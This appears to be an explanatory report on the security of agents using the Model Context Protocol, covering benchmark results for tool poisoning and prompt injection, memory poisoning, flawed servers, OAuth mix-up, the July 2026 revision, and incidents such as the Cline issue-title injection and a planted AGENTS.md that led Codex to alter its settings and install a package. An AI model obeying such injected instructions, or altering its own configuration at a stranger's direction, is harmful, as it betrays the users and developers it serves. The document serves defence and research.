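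| Attack | Method | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope parameter | The tool's schema has a field for information that the task does not need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| User impersonation | The result reads like a new message from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| False error | The result reports a failure and sets a harmful step as the remedy | 39.2% | 1.3% |
| Prompt injection in the description | The description contains a harmful instruction | 20.2% | 48.9% |
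| Retrieval injection | An honest tool returns a document that contains a harmful instruction | 20.0% | 30.0% |

The highest figure needs two qualifications. In the example that Zhang and colleagues give, the extra field asks for the name of the language model, which is not sensitive, and a model might be more careful with a password. The agent also had no honest tool for the same job. In a related test, where an honest tool was available and the hostile one advertised itself as the best, the rate fell to 42.5%. The result still matters because the attack contains no instruction, only a blank field that the model fills in.

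GPT-5's overall average of 37.2% combines two very different results. The model almost never followed instructions that a tool's result presented as a user's message or an error, but it followed nearly half of those in tool descriptions. Its developers may have trained it mainly against attacks through tool results, which are older and better known, though the benchmark cannot confirm that.

Combining methods did not always help the attacker. Combining an injected tool description with user impersonation succeeded 56.1% of the time, more often than either method alone. But a false error message succeeded only 14.6% of the time when the agent first had to pick the hostile tool over an honest one with a similar name.

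### The confused deputy

In all these attacks, the hostile server gets the agent to do something the server has no right to do itself. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

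An agent is an especially easy deputy to confuse because it accepts instructions in ordinary language from anyone whose text reaches its context, whereas Hardy's compiler accepted only a file name from the user. The software developer Simon Willison links prompt injection to the confused deputy because, he writes, language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens", though that is too strong for the best models of 2026.

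Identity checks do not stop the attack. In the shadowing experiment, the email service received a valid request from an agent with permission to send email. In Microsoft's scenario, the query for invoices ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the data went to a server on the company's approved list. Wang and colleagues used poisoned descriptions that work through legitimate tools partly because a host may restrict what a new tool can do without restricting established ones.

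The danger is greatest when an agent can access private data, read text from strangers and send data out. Willison warns that MCP makes it easy to combine these abilities. A user might connect one server for company files, one for reading web pages and one for email, each harmless by itself.

### Tests on finished applications

People mostly use models inside an application, which may add its own warnings, confirmation dialogs or limits. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its default settings. Each attack was run 15 times. The table shows success rates for the attacks closest to those described above.

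| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description changed after approval | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Shadowing | 20.0% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Instructions in outside content | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |

The 100% success rate for tool poisoning comes from repeating one scripted attack, so it does not show that every poisoned description would work. The 0% rate is not clear evidence of a successful defence either. Yang and colleagues recorded no refusals in those 15 runs and count technical failures separately, so the attack probably failed to run properly.

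*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) compares how seven applications handled four poisoned tools in tests run in November 2025. The tools tried to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a script from the internet. Of the 28 verdicts, one per application for each attack, 16 were "safe", 7 "partial" and 5 "unsafe".

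The paper reports attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. Each rate is based on four verdicts, and Claude Desktop's include one "partial", because the logging tool remained available even though the agent did not run it automatically. Two applications passed the deceptive-link test because they run in a text terminal, where the agent could not produce a clickable link, so their "safe" verdicts are weak evidence of security. In the script test, Cursor and another application, Cline, ran the script when the tester explicitly told them to, which is a less serious failure than obeying a hidden instruction.

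Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, since applications with the same model gave different results. Several did run Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor, which failed every test, chose among several models by default, so its results could come from the model, the application or both. The study's evidence about what users can see is more convincing. Claude Desktop and Cline show all the inputs of a call in their approval dialogs, but users have to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen data can be out of view. The journal version, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), adds that "safe" means only that an application resisted these attacks.

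### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The success rates in these studies measure different events, as the table shows. The last two rows are studies from October and November 2026.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 model settings | The model writes the harmful call | 36.5% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 models | The attacker's goal is met when real tools run | 40.4% on average |
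| Yang and colleagues | 3 applications | The run breaks a security rule | 0% to 100%, depending on the attack |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 applications | A tester judges the attack complete and undetected | 0 to 4 of 4 attacks |
| Birhan and colleagues | 9 models | A log shows the attack, or another language model judges that it worked | 64.4% on average |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models in 12 set-ups | The agent sends the harmful call, contacts the attacker or leaks a secret | 22.9% overall |

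Even results for the same product can conflict. Tool poisoning worked on Claude Desktop in all 15 of Yang and colleagues' runs, while Huang and colleagues rated the same application "safe" against three of their four poisoned tools. The two teams used different Claude models and tool descriptions, and either difference could explain the conflict.

Some attacks also succeed whatever the model does. In one of Birhan and colleagues' scenarios, a server reports that a task went well while its own code opens a remote connection for the attacker. The model sees only the report. Another attack redirects the network connection between client and server, and succeeded against every model. A high average over such attacks reflects the surrounding software as much as the model. Success rates also differed by scoring method when the researchers scored six attacks both from logs and with a language model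 as judge.

Shaikh and Montaruli show how much the success rate depends on what counts as a successful attack. Their 22.9% rate covers 2,113 successful attacks. In 64.9% of those, the only evidence was that the agent had sent the harmful call. In 23.0% the agent had contacted the attacker's address, and in 12.1% a planted secret had arrived there. Confirmed theft thus occurred in about 2.8% of all tests. That figure is more useful for estimating losses, while the 22.9% is more useful for judging whether models obey hostile text.

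The first four studies in the table are also becoming dated. Nearly all the models they tested came out in 2025 or earlier, and MCPTox includes GPT-3.5.

### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

MCPTox and MCP Security Bench both conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. *When the Manual Lies* calls this a "Paradox of Capability". In its tests, the five most capable models carried out the attack in over 89% of cases, while the attack sometimes failed on a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, because the model could not complete all the steps required.

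In MCPTox, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% in the model with 8 billion weights. The rate did not rise or fall steadily with model size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6% from the smallest model to the largest. In MCP Security Bench, GPT-5 completed 84.3% of its tasks while under attack, the second-highest share of the ten models, but its attack success rate was below average.

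Results for 2026 models contradict the general claim. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models. Amazon's Nova Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 49.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, among the most capable models in the test, had the lowest, at 0.4%. Of 530 attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, 8 succeeded and 223 led to explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. Refusals on that scale are new, since no model in MCPTox refused even 3% of the time.

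A model can recognise an attack and still comply with it. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes flagged a description as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. The test used a fixed set of mostly known techniques, so an attacker who tailors the text to one model might succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

Birhan and colleagues got much higher rates and a different pattern. For attacks that came through servers and their tools, the rates were:

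| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 70.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.9% |

Two old models small enough for a home computer fall among the leading models of 2026 in this table, not at either end, where they would be if capability consistently made models easier or harder to mislead. Part of the difference between 44.2% for Opus 4.7 and 1.5% for its successor may come from attacks that the model could not see, and the rest from different scenarios and scoring.

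*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on WebMCP, a related technology that lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. Attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions mostly worked less well on the newer models. The success rates of three of them fell from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17%. Attacks that abused the way pages register tools hardly changed, because they don't depend on the model's judgement. One succeeded 100% of the time against both generations, and another fell from 100% to 94%.

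Most likely, very weak models are protected because they can't carry out an attack with several steps, while the outcome for models that can depends largely on how their developers trained them to treat text from tools. The comparison of frameworks supports this. Nine of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested had almost the same overall rate, between 23% and 26%. Two did better by accident, Pydantic AI (16.6%) because it rejects tools with duplicate names and AG2 (4.6%) because it restricts what its agents can execute.

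### Instructions that stay in memory

A prompt injection can outlast its session if the text gets into the agent's saved notes or a company's searchable collection of documents. Both usually work by retrieval. The software converts each stored text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with a new question, and loads the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's.

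An attacker can plant text in the store of notes and documents that an agent uses. A hostile page or tool result can get the agent to save a note, or the attacker can add a document directly. The text lies unused, perhaps for weeks, until a user asks about a related subject. The software then retrieves the text and puts it into the context, where the model may treat it as the user's own earlier instruction or as company policy. The model's weights never change, and a different model connected to the same store would read the same text.

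Zhaorun Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can take very little planted text. Their attack, AgentPoison, used an automatic search to find a trigger phrase that made any question containing it closely match their planted entries, so that the software would retrieve those entries and seldom any others. In tests on agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, and hardly affected ordinary questions. The attacker has to get the trigger into the victim's question, much as with a backdoor in the weights.

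Simpler attacks need no such trigger, and their results vary widely. In MCP Security Bench, instructions planted in retrieved documents never worked on five of the ten models but worked 75% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.1, which also had the highest overall attack success rate.

Newer agents are still vulnerable. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested attacks through skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It paired models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with various harnesses. Attacks using poisoned documents and knowledge stores succeeded in 26 of 45 trials, while attempts to introduce a compromised software package succeeded in 4 of 45, so these agents seem to resist unsafe installations better than false information. Each of the nine pairings faced only five cases of each kind, so small differences between pairings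 mean little, but every pairing failed at least two of the five tests with poisoned knowledge.

This fits Feng and colleagues' finding about corrupted memory. Agents are supposed to rely on their memory, and stored notes often don't record who wrote them.

The journal version of the seven-application study also suggests that repeated contact with poisoned descriptions could make a model gradually "learn unsafe operational norms", but it reports no experiment on this. A model with fixed weights starts each session unchanged, so this drift could build up only through something the agent saves, such as notes, a list of preferred tools or past conversations. Someone who suspects such an attack can therefore look for it in the saved files, which people can read, and remove it by deleting them.

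## How secure are the Model Context Protocol and the software built on it?

A hostile server attacks the model through text, but attackers can also exploit ordinary faults in the software around the model. Who can repair a fault depends on whether it is in the MCP specification, a development kit or a single server. The specification sets the rules for every MCP program, so only its maintainers can correct a faulty rule. Development kits are code libraries for building clients and servers, and a fault in a kit affects every program that includes it until the program's developers update their copy. A fault in a single server affects only the people who run or use it.

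By July 2026, developers had downloaded the TypeScript and Python kits more than a billion times each, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. Anthropic reported that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers. The official public registry, where anyone can publish, held 21,643 servers in August, when Kraishan (2026) copied all of it for *Same Name, Different Server*. About half of the servers whose code Kraishan examined had no stars on GitHub, which suggests that many of them have few users.

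### A missing login check in one server

nginx-ui is a web page for managing nginx, a program that runs websites. Its developers added MCP support so that an AI assistant could change a site's configuration. In March 2026 Pluto Security, the company that discovered the flaw, found that this support used two web addresses. One opened the connection that carries answers back to the client, and it required a login. The other received the tool calls, and it checked only a list of permitted network addresses. On a new installation that list was empty, which the software treated as permission for everyone.

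The second address gave access to twelve tools, seven of which could change the configuration or restart the server. An attacker who reached these tools could route a site's traffic through their own machine and capture passwords. OSV's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026), the entry for this flaw in a public vulnerability database, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and assumes that the attacker needs no login. Pluto's account is less clear on that point, because its example attack begins with an authenticated request to obtain a session number.

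Pluto found 2,689 copies of nginx-ui reachable from the internet. Its search identified the product but not the version, so some of these copies may not have been vulnerable. The developers fixed the flaw with a single line that added the login check to the second address, and they added an automatic test that both addresses refuse anyone who isn't logged in. They released the fix eleven days after Pluto's report. Pluto says version 2.3.4 contains the fix, but the official record still lists 2.3.5 as vulnerable, so Rapid7 (2026), a security company, advised people to install 2.3.6. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026) confirmed that attackers were already using the flaw by then.

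This attack does not involve the model. Pluto reports similar gaps in several other MCP servers and blames the practice of adding MCP to a finished application without carrying over its existing login checks.

### How many public servers have flaws?

Surveys of public servers have produced very different results, partly because they count different things. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of evidence. A candidate is a code path through which an attacker's input could plausibly reach a dangerous operation. A reported finding also includes a sketch of an attack and its expected effect. A finding is confirmed only when a person has reproduced that effect in an isolated test environment.

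Their scanner, which combines a language model with conventional program analysis, examined 10,121 servers from several marketplaces and GitHub and produced 27,123 reports. The researchers drew 100 servers, balanced by programming language and marketplace, and tested 150 reports by hand. They confirmed 124, or 83%. Several reports can concern the same server, so the total of 27,123 does not show what share of servers have a flaw.

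Nearly a third of the reports involved two or more tools that are dangerous only in combination. In one example, a server's command tool refuses to run deletion commands, but another tool can write files, so an attacker can write the forbidden command into a file and have the command tool run that file. A reviewer who inspects each tool separately would miss these combinations. The researchers tested 20 of these reports and confirmed 19. The study assumes an attacker who can already call the tools, so a confirmed report shows what that attacker could do with them. It doesn't show that a stranger can reach them.

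Kraishan obtained the source code of 14,353 registry servers and searched it for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness. To measure the scanner's errors, Kraishan labelled 294 of its alarms by hand, and also 120 files in which it had found nothing. Only 56% of the alarms were correct. The study then corrects each class of weakness separately:

corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × share of alarms that were correct

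The most common serious weakness was accepting network connections too freely, for example because the developer had switched off the login. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers (9.6%) for this, and 71% of the checked alarms were correct, so the corrected figure is 6.8%. For command injection, where outside text ends up in a system command, the scanner flagged 1.06% of servers, but only 7 of 42 checked alarms were correct, which lowers the figure to 0.18%. Across all serious classes of weakness, the scanner flagged 11.1% of servers, and about 7.6% probably had a real weakness. One person did all the checking, and the corrected figures don't account for flaws the scanner missed.

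Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries, and their tool identified 833 as vulnerable. Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers with automatic code analysis and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2%.

| Survey | Servers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
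| Kraishan | 14,353 from the official registry | Servers with a serious alarm | 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correction |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 from marketplaces and GitHub | Reported findings | 27,123, with 124 of 150 tested ones confirmed |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 from six registries | Servers the tool identified as vulnerable | 833, or 1.2% of those collected |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Servers with a general vulnerability | 7.2% |

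These rows do not show a trend. Kraishan's pattern search found nothing in 85% of servers, while Zha and colleagues' scanner averaged 2.7 reports per server. Both results can be right, because a tool that reads any file its caller names is a flaw under Zha and colleagues' assumptions but matches none of the obvious patterns Kraishan searched for. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) also found that more than half of the projects listed on six marketplaces were invalid or of low value.

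Source code does not show how people have set up a server. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers on the internet and found that 91.8% of those it audited did not use OAuth, the standard login system for MCP, though some may use another kind of key. It also found 687 instances of tools that offered a command shell with no access control of any kind. Over about three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared, so counts like these soon go out of date.

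### Where the 5.5% figure comes from

In a study by Hasan and colleagues, a scanner built for MCP flagged 5.5% of servers for tool poisoning. Articles about MCP often report this as the share of servers that contain tool poisoning, but a scanner can flag a tool because its description gives the model firm orders, such as "always call this first", which harmless tools also do.

Later, larger searches found far fewer poisoned descriptions. Li and Gao's tool marked 18 descriptions as suspicious among 67,057 servers, and Kraishan's found none in 14,353, which puts the rate of openly worded poisoning below about 0.03% in that population. Pattern matching would miss a malicious instruction that is worded unusually, and a server can add one after a scan. Even so, 5.5% looks much too high an estimate of the share of public servers that are malicious.

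Other widely repeated percentages have weaker support. HOL's online article *MCP Tool Poisoning* repeats the claim that 43% of tested servers were vulnerable to command injection, but does not name the scan or explain how the servers were sampled. Kraishan's corrected figure for the same weakness is more than 200 times smaller.

### The same name, a different server

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Just over half had changed their registry description, their software packages or their web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these silent changes were probably rewritten descriptions, which are usually harmless. But 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host while keeping their name, and the protocol does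 not alert users who have already installed them.

Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves was malicious, and most were surely routine. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a change of hosting company from a takeover. The registry also does not record tool definitions, so it cannot be used to check whether a tool's description changed after users approved it.

### The command that starts a local server

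A client usually starts a local server as a program on the same machine and exchanges text with it through the program's standard input and output (STDIO). To start the server, the client runs a command from its configuration. In April 2026 OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this step as a critical vulnerability in the official kits for every programming language. A kit runs whatever command it receives, and if the command does not start an MCP server, the kit returns an error only after running it.

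This is harmless when the application's developer writes the command, but dangerous when the application lets outsiders supply it, for instance through a settings page on the internet. OX Security found six live platforms with this mistake and ran commands on them. One of them, Letta, offered only remote connections in its interface, but its server also accepted local ones. The code editor Windsurf had a different weakness. Its agent could edit the file that lists the commands, so a prompt injection could add one. OX calls that attack "zero-click", though by its own account the victim first copies a prompt from the attacker's website.

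OX estimated the reach at over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The attack requires an application that lets outsiders choose the command, and download counts don't show how many applications do. The firmer evidence is OX's list of ten affected products, each with an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Three were marked as patched when OX published the list.

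OX asked Anthropic to change the kits, either by restricting them to approved commands or by making developers switch on a setting with an obvious warning in its name. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, the makers of two popular libraries, LangChain and FastMCP, gave similar answers, and Anthropic later changed its security notes to recommend caution with STDIO. The maintainers' reasoning, given in the Model Context Protocol security policy, is that a malicious local server can run any code simply because someone started it, and that the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox".

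The maintainers have a point, because the function is meant to start programs, and other general-purpose functions for starting programs are no safer with untrusted input. OX also has a point, because so many teams made the same mistake that a safer default would have prevented real harm. But the list of approved commands OX proposed might have helped less than OX suggests, since OX got around such a list in the application Flowise by giving an approved command unexpected options. A list of complete commands, including their options, would be stronger. For now, each application's developers must fix the problem themselves.

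Official kits have also had bugs that nobody defends as intended. HOL describes one in the Python kit, CVE-2026-52869. The kit matched incoming requests to a user's session by session number alone, so anyone who learned the number could send messages in that session, whatever login they used. Malicious servers can also exploit flaws in client software. One flaw in mcp-remote, a connector with more than 437,000 downloads, let a malicious remote server run commands on the machine of anyone who connected to it.

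### OAuth, and a hole in the specification

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. "Sign in with Google" buttons build on it. MCP uses it for servers on the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns the roles: the MCP server holds the protected data or tools, the client wants to use them, and an authorization server checks the user's identity and issues access tokens, which are strings that work like temporary keys. The exchange goes as follows:

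1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens the user's browser there.
3. The user logs in and approves the access.
4. The authorization server sends a short-lived code back to the client through the browser.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and proves in the process that it is the same client that started the exchange.
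6. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the authorization server issued the token for this particular server.

The last check stops a server from taking a token it has received and using it somewhere else.

The flaw was in steps 4 and 5. An agent may use many MCP servers, each with its own authorization server, and an attacker may control one of those authorization servers. Earlier versions of the specification did not require clients to check which authorization server had sent a code. In a mix-up attack, an attacker could therefore trick a client into sending a legitimate authorization server's code to the attacker's own. Any client that followed the specification and used more than one authorization server was potentially exposed.

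Under the July 2026 revision, authorization servers should include their identity with the code but don't have to, and clients must compare any identity they receive with the one they recorded at the start. If a server neither includes its identity nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check, so the maintainers' claim that the revision "closes" the hole is slightly too strong. They expect to require servers to include their identity in a later version.

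### Authorization from 2024 to 2026

The specification has had five versions, each named after its date.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None defined |
| March 2025 | Introduced OAuth, with standard web addresses that clients could fall back on |
| June 2025 | Replaced those addresses with a document in which each server names its authorization server |
| November 2025 | Recommended that clients identify themselves through a web address they control |
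| July 2026 | Added the identity check, and tied a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them |

The fallback addresses were guesses at where a login page would be, and the June 2025 version dropped them, according to Descope, a company that sells login software. The rules from that month (Model Context Protocol, 2025) still recommended dynamic registration, in which a client sends its details to an authorization server and automatically receives an identifier. This is convenient when a client connects to a server for the first time, but the client can register under any name. Since November 2025, the rules have instead recommended that the identifier be a web address where the client publishes its details, so an impostor would need control of that address.

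Authorization is optional in every version of the protocol. The OAuth rules do not cover local STDIO servers, which get passwords and keys from the settings of the machine they run on.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

Before July 2026, a client and a remote server began with a handshake, after which the server could assign a session number and keep a record of the client. The client then had to keep returning to the machine that held its record, which made it hard to spread traffic over many machines. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the new version removes both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so any machine can answer.

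A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The maintainers argue that handles work better than hidden session data because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to another.

The revision also changes how a server asks for something during a task. It can no longer send the client a request of its own at any moment, but has to ask in its reply to a call that the client made. Model Context Protocol (2026), the official list of changes, deprecates several older features as well, which means that they still work but new programs should not adopt them:

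- Sampling let a server ask the client's own language model to write text for it.
- Roots told a server which folders it should work in.
- Logging sent a server's log messages through the protocol.
- Dynamic registration gives way to identifiers that are web addresses.
- HTTP+SSE, an old way to connect to remote servers, gives way to a newer one.

The maintainers will keep deprecated features for at least twelve months. Deprecating HTTP+SSE, the last item on the list, should help security over time because it uses the pair of addresses that led to the nginx-ui mistake. In Kraishan's census, 44.2% of servers that declared HTTP+SSE had a serious alarm, against 12.3% for its successor. These alarms are uncorrected, and servers that declare HTTP+SSE also tend to be older and less well maintained.

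The revision also makes MCP Apps, which are interfaces supplied by servers, an official extension. A server can send a form or dashboard as a small web page, and the host displays it inside the conversation in a sandboxed frame that separates it from the rest of the application.

| Attack | What the revision changes |
|---|---|
| Using a stolen session number | Removes protocol sessions, though a careless server may accept a stolen handle |
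| Authorization mix-up | Clients reject a wrong identity when the authorization server includes one |
| Unprompted requests from a server | The server has to wait for a call from the client |
| Missing login check on a server | Deprecates the two-address connection, but a server may still have no login |
| Outside input in a launch command | Nothing |
| Hidden instructions in descriptions or results | Nothing |

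Clients can subscribe to a notice that a server's list of tools has changed. But the server sends that notice, so a hostile server can change a tool's description without sending it.

### What developers now have to check themselves

*The New MCP Specification*, written by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri at the security company Akamai shortly before the release, concludes that the revision moves important security work from the protocol to developers. In its clearest example, a server issues predictable handles and does not check who presents them, so an attacker can guess one and take over another user's task. The specification warns developers to verify such data but does not prescribe a method.

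They describe other, similar duties. Requests can now carry extra information about the client, but nothing proves that it is true, so a server must not rely on it to decide that a request comes from an administrator. Requests also repeat the tool's name in a header, which network equipment reads first. A security gateway can then block a tool by name, but an attacker might put a harmless name in the header and a different one in the body. The specification defines an error for such mismatches, which helps only if the server checks for them. Servers also need limits on long-running tasks, because a client can start one with little effort and use up a lot of the server's computing resources.

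Interfaces shown in the chat window can expose users to stored cross-site scripting, an old web vulnerability. An attacker could store a script in a customer record, for example, and a server that doesn't escape the record's contents would later include the script in a page it sends to someone else. The sandbox should keep the script away from the rest of the application, but the script can still read what the page displays or show a fake password prompt.

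Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, goes further and treats the handle as a credential that a prompt injection could steal from the conversation. The handle works as a credential only on servers that accept it as proof of identity. If a server checks the access token on every request and records which user received which handle, no one else can use a stolen handle. Kale recommends essentially this check. It does not stop an injection that makes the user's own agent misuse the handle, because that request carries the right token.

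Akamai, which sells protection for MCP traffic, credits the revision in its post with some older improvements, such as the move to modern OAuth rules, which earlier versions already required. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), published by the foundation that hosts MCP, more modestly describes the authorization changes as applying practices that large companies have used for years. That familiarity should make the changes easier to adopt correctly.

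The critics also make the old arrangement sound safer than it was. As the bug in the Python kit shows, protocol sessions did not guarantee that anyone checked who was using them. But one fix to that kit could protect every server that installed the update, whereas a mistake in how a server handles its own identifiers has to be found and fixed in that server. Experienced teams may well end up with better security than before, but the developers of the registry's many small servers, who often leave out even a login, are the most likely to get the new checks wrong.

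### What authentication can prove

An access token shows a server that a user approved a client's access. The encrypted connection shows the client that it has reached the intended web address, and the new check shows it which authorization server sent a code. A company that uses all three correctly can be confident that its agent is dealing with its payment provider and not an impostor.

None of these checks examines the text that a server sends, so the approved server in Microsoft's invoice scenario would have passed them all even after its tool description changed. The Model Context Protocol specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and that developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted "unless obtained from a trusted server". That exception covers only what the server's owner wrote, not text that strangers put into a trusted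 system, such as support tickets.

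## Which attacks have been seen outside the laboratory?

Attacks on users of tool-connected agents have appeared since at least September 2025. The six incidents below are among the best documented. In two of them, an attacker used text to manipulate a language model. In the other four, attackers spread ordinary malicious software among people who use agents, and the attacks did not depend on a model error.

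| Incident | Entry point | Was the model deceived? | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, January and February 2026 | The title of a public bug report | Very probably | An unwanted program, in about 4,000 downloads |
| Planted instruction file, October 2026 | A text file in a Downloads folder | Yes | None, because security software stopped it |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | The code of an MCP server | No | Stolen emails, number unknown |
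| ClawHavoc, January and February 2026 | Add-ons in a public marketplace | Mainly the users were | Hundreds of malicious add-ons on offer, victims unknown |
| Miasma, June 2026 | A contributor's stolen account | Apparently not | 73 code repositories offline and other people's builds broken |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | An editor's marketplace | No | A tampered extension on offer for 11 hours |

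### A bug report that reached a software release

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Claude to sort the bug reports, called issues, that anyone can file on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the mistake was letting Claude run shell commands while it read these issues, which meant any GitHub user could try to give it orders.

In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, describes how an issue's title could lead to a tampered release of Cline. Claude follows an instruction in the title and installs the attacker's code, which plants altered files in a cache, a store of temporary files that Cline's automated jobs share. The job that builds a new version every night then loads those files, and the attacker gets the keys for publishing Cline. Only the first step depends on the model, and the rest is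 conventional hacking. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the injected command every time.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from GitHub archives and found that an unknown user had exploited the flaw by opening the issue on 28 January with an injected instruction in the title. Bargury thinks this person copied the method from a test project that Khan had left public.

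When Khan published the flaw on 9 February, Cline removed the automated sorting within half an hour. It also tried to replace its publishing keys, but deleted the wrong one. The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working keys. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all. On 17 February someone used the key Cline had failed to delete to publish an altered version of its command-line program on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages.

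The altered version installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes because a user account had published it by hand, whereas earlier releases had come from an automated process that leaves a verifiable record. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that people and build systems downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. One machine can account for several downloads, and OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so this figure does not mean that 4,000 developers had malware on their machines.

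Cline and Likhith disagree about how harmful the attack was. Cline says that nobody accessed user data and that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". Likhith replies that OpenClaw has wide access to the machine and keeps running after the user removes Cline, and also points to a critical flaw in OpenClaw. That flaw probably did not matter here, because it affected only versions from before 29 January and the altered package fetched the newest one. Still, few companies would consider an unrequested agent with full disk access harmless. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security team noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

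The evidence linking the injected issue to the stolen key is strong but circumstantial. Khan found failed nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of cache tampering, and calls the issue sorter "the most obvious path" in. Bargury is more confident of the link and suspects that a bug hunter was giving a demonstration. The payload was benign, and the same account had just been testing a project that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters to attack.

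Cline has since dropped the automated sorting and no longer keeps long-lived publishing keys for npm. It also now checks that revoked keys no longer work, which would have prevented the February release.

### Instructions in a Downloads folder

Coding agents look for a file of standing instructions in the folder where they start. Codex calls this file AGENTS.md, and developers use it to explain how to work on a project. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. An agent following it was about to install a known malicious npm package when Forever Security's software intervened, and no malicious code ran.

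Nobody knows how the file got onto the real machine. Forever Security built a web page that saved a file to the Downloads folder by itself, but this does not show that the attacker used the same route.

It is unclear what the package would have done on the customer's computer. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows, yet the planted file relied on a job launcher that exists only on Macs.

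Forever Security then ran the attacker's file, a long document that looked like routine engineering guidelines with the harmful part near the end, in an isolated virtual machine. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex refuses a short request to install the package, so the length and dull tone seem to matter. When given any task in that folder, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once.

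The change to the settings made the attack persist. It registered a new MCP server, supposedly a set of project tools, that ran the installation command when started. Codex starts its registered servers whenever it launches, and these settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command, whatever folder the user was working in. Deleting the instruction file would not have stopped this. The attack needed no bug in MCP, because clients normally start local servers by running a command.

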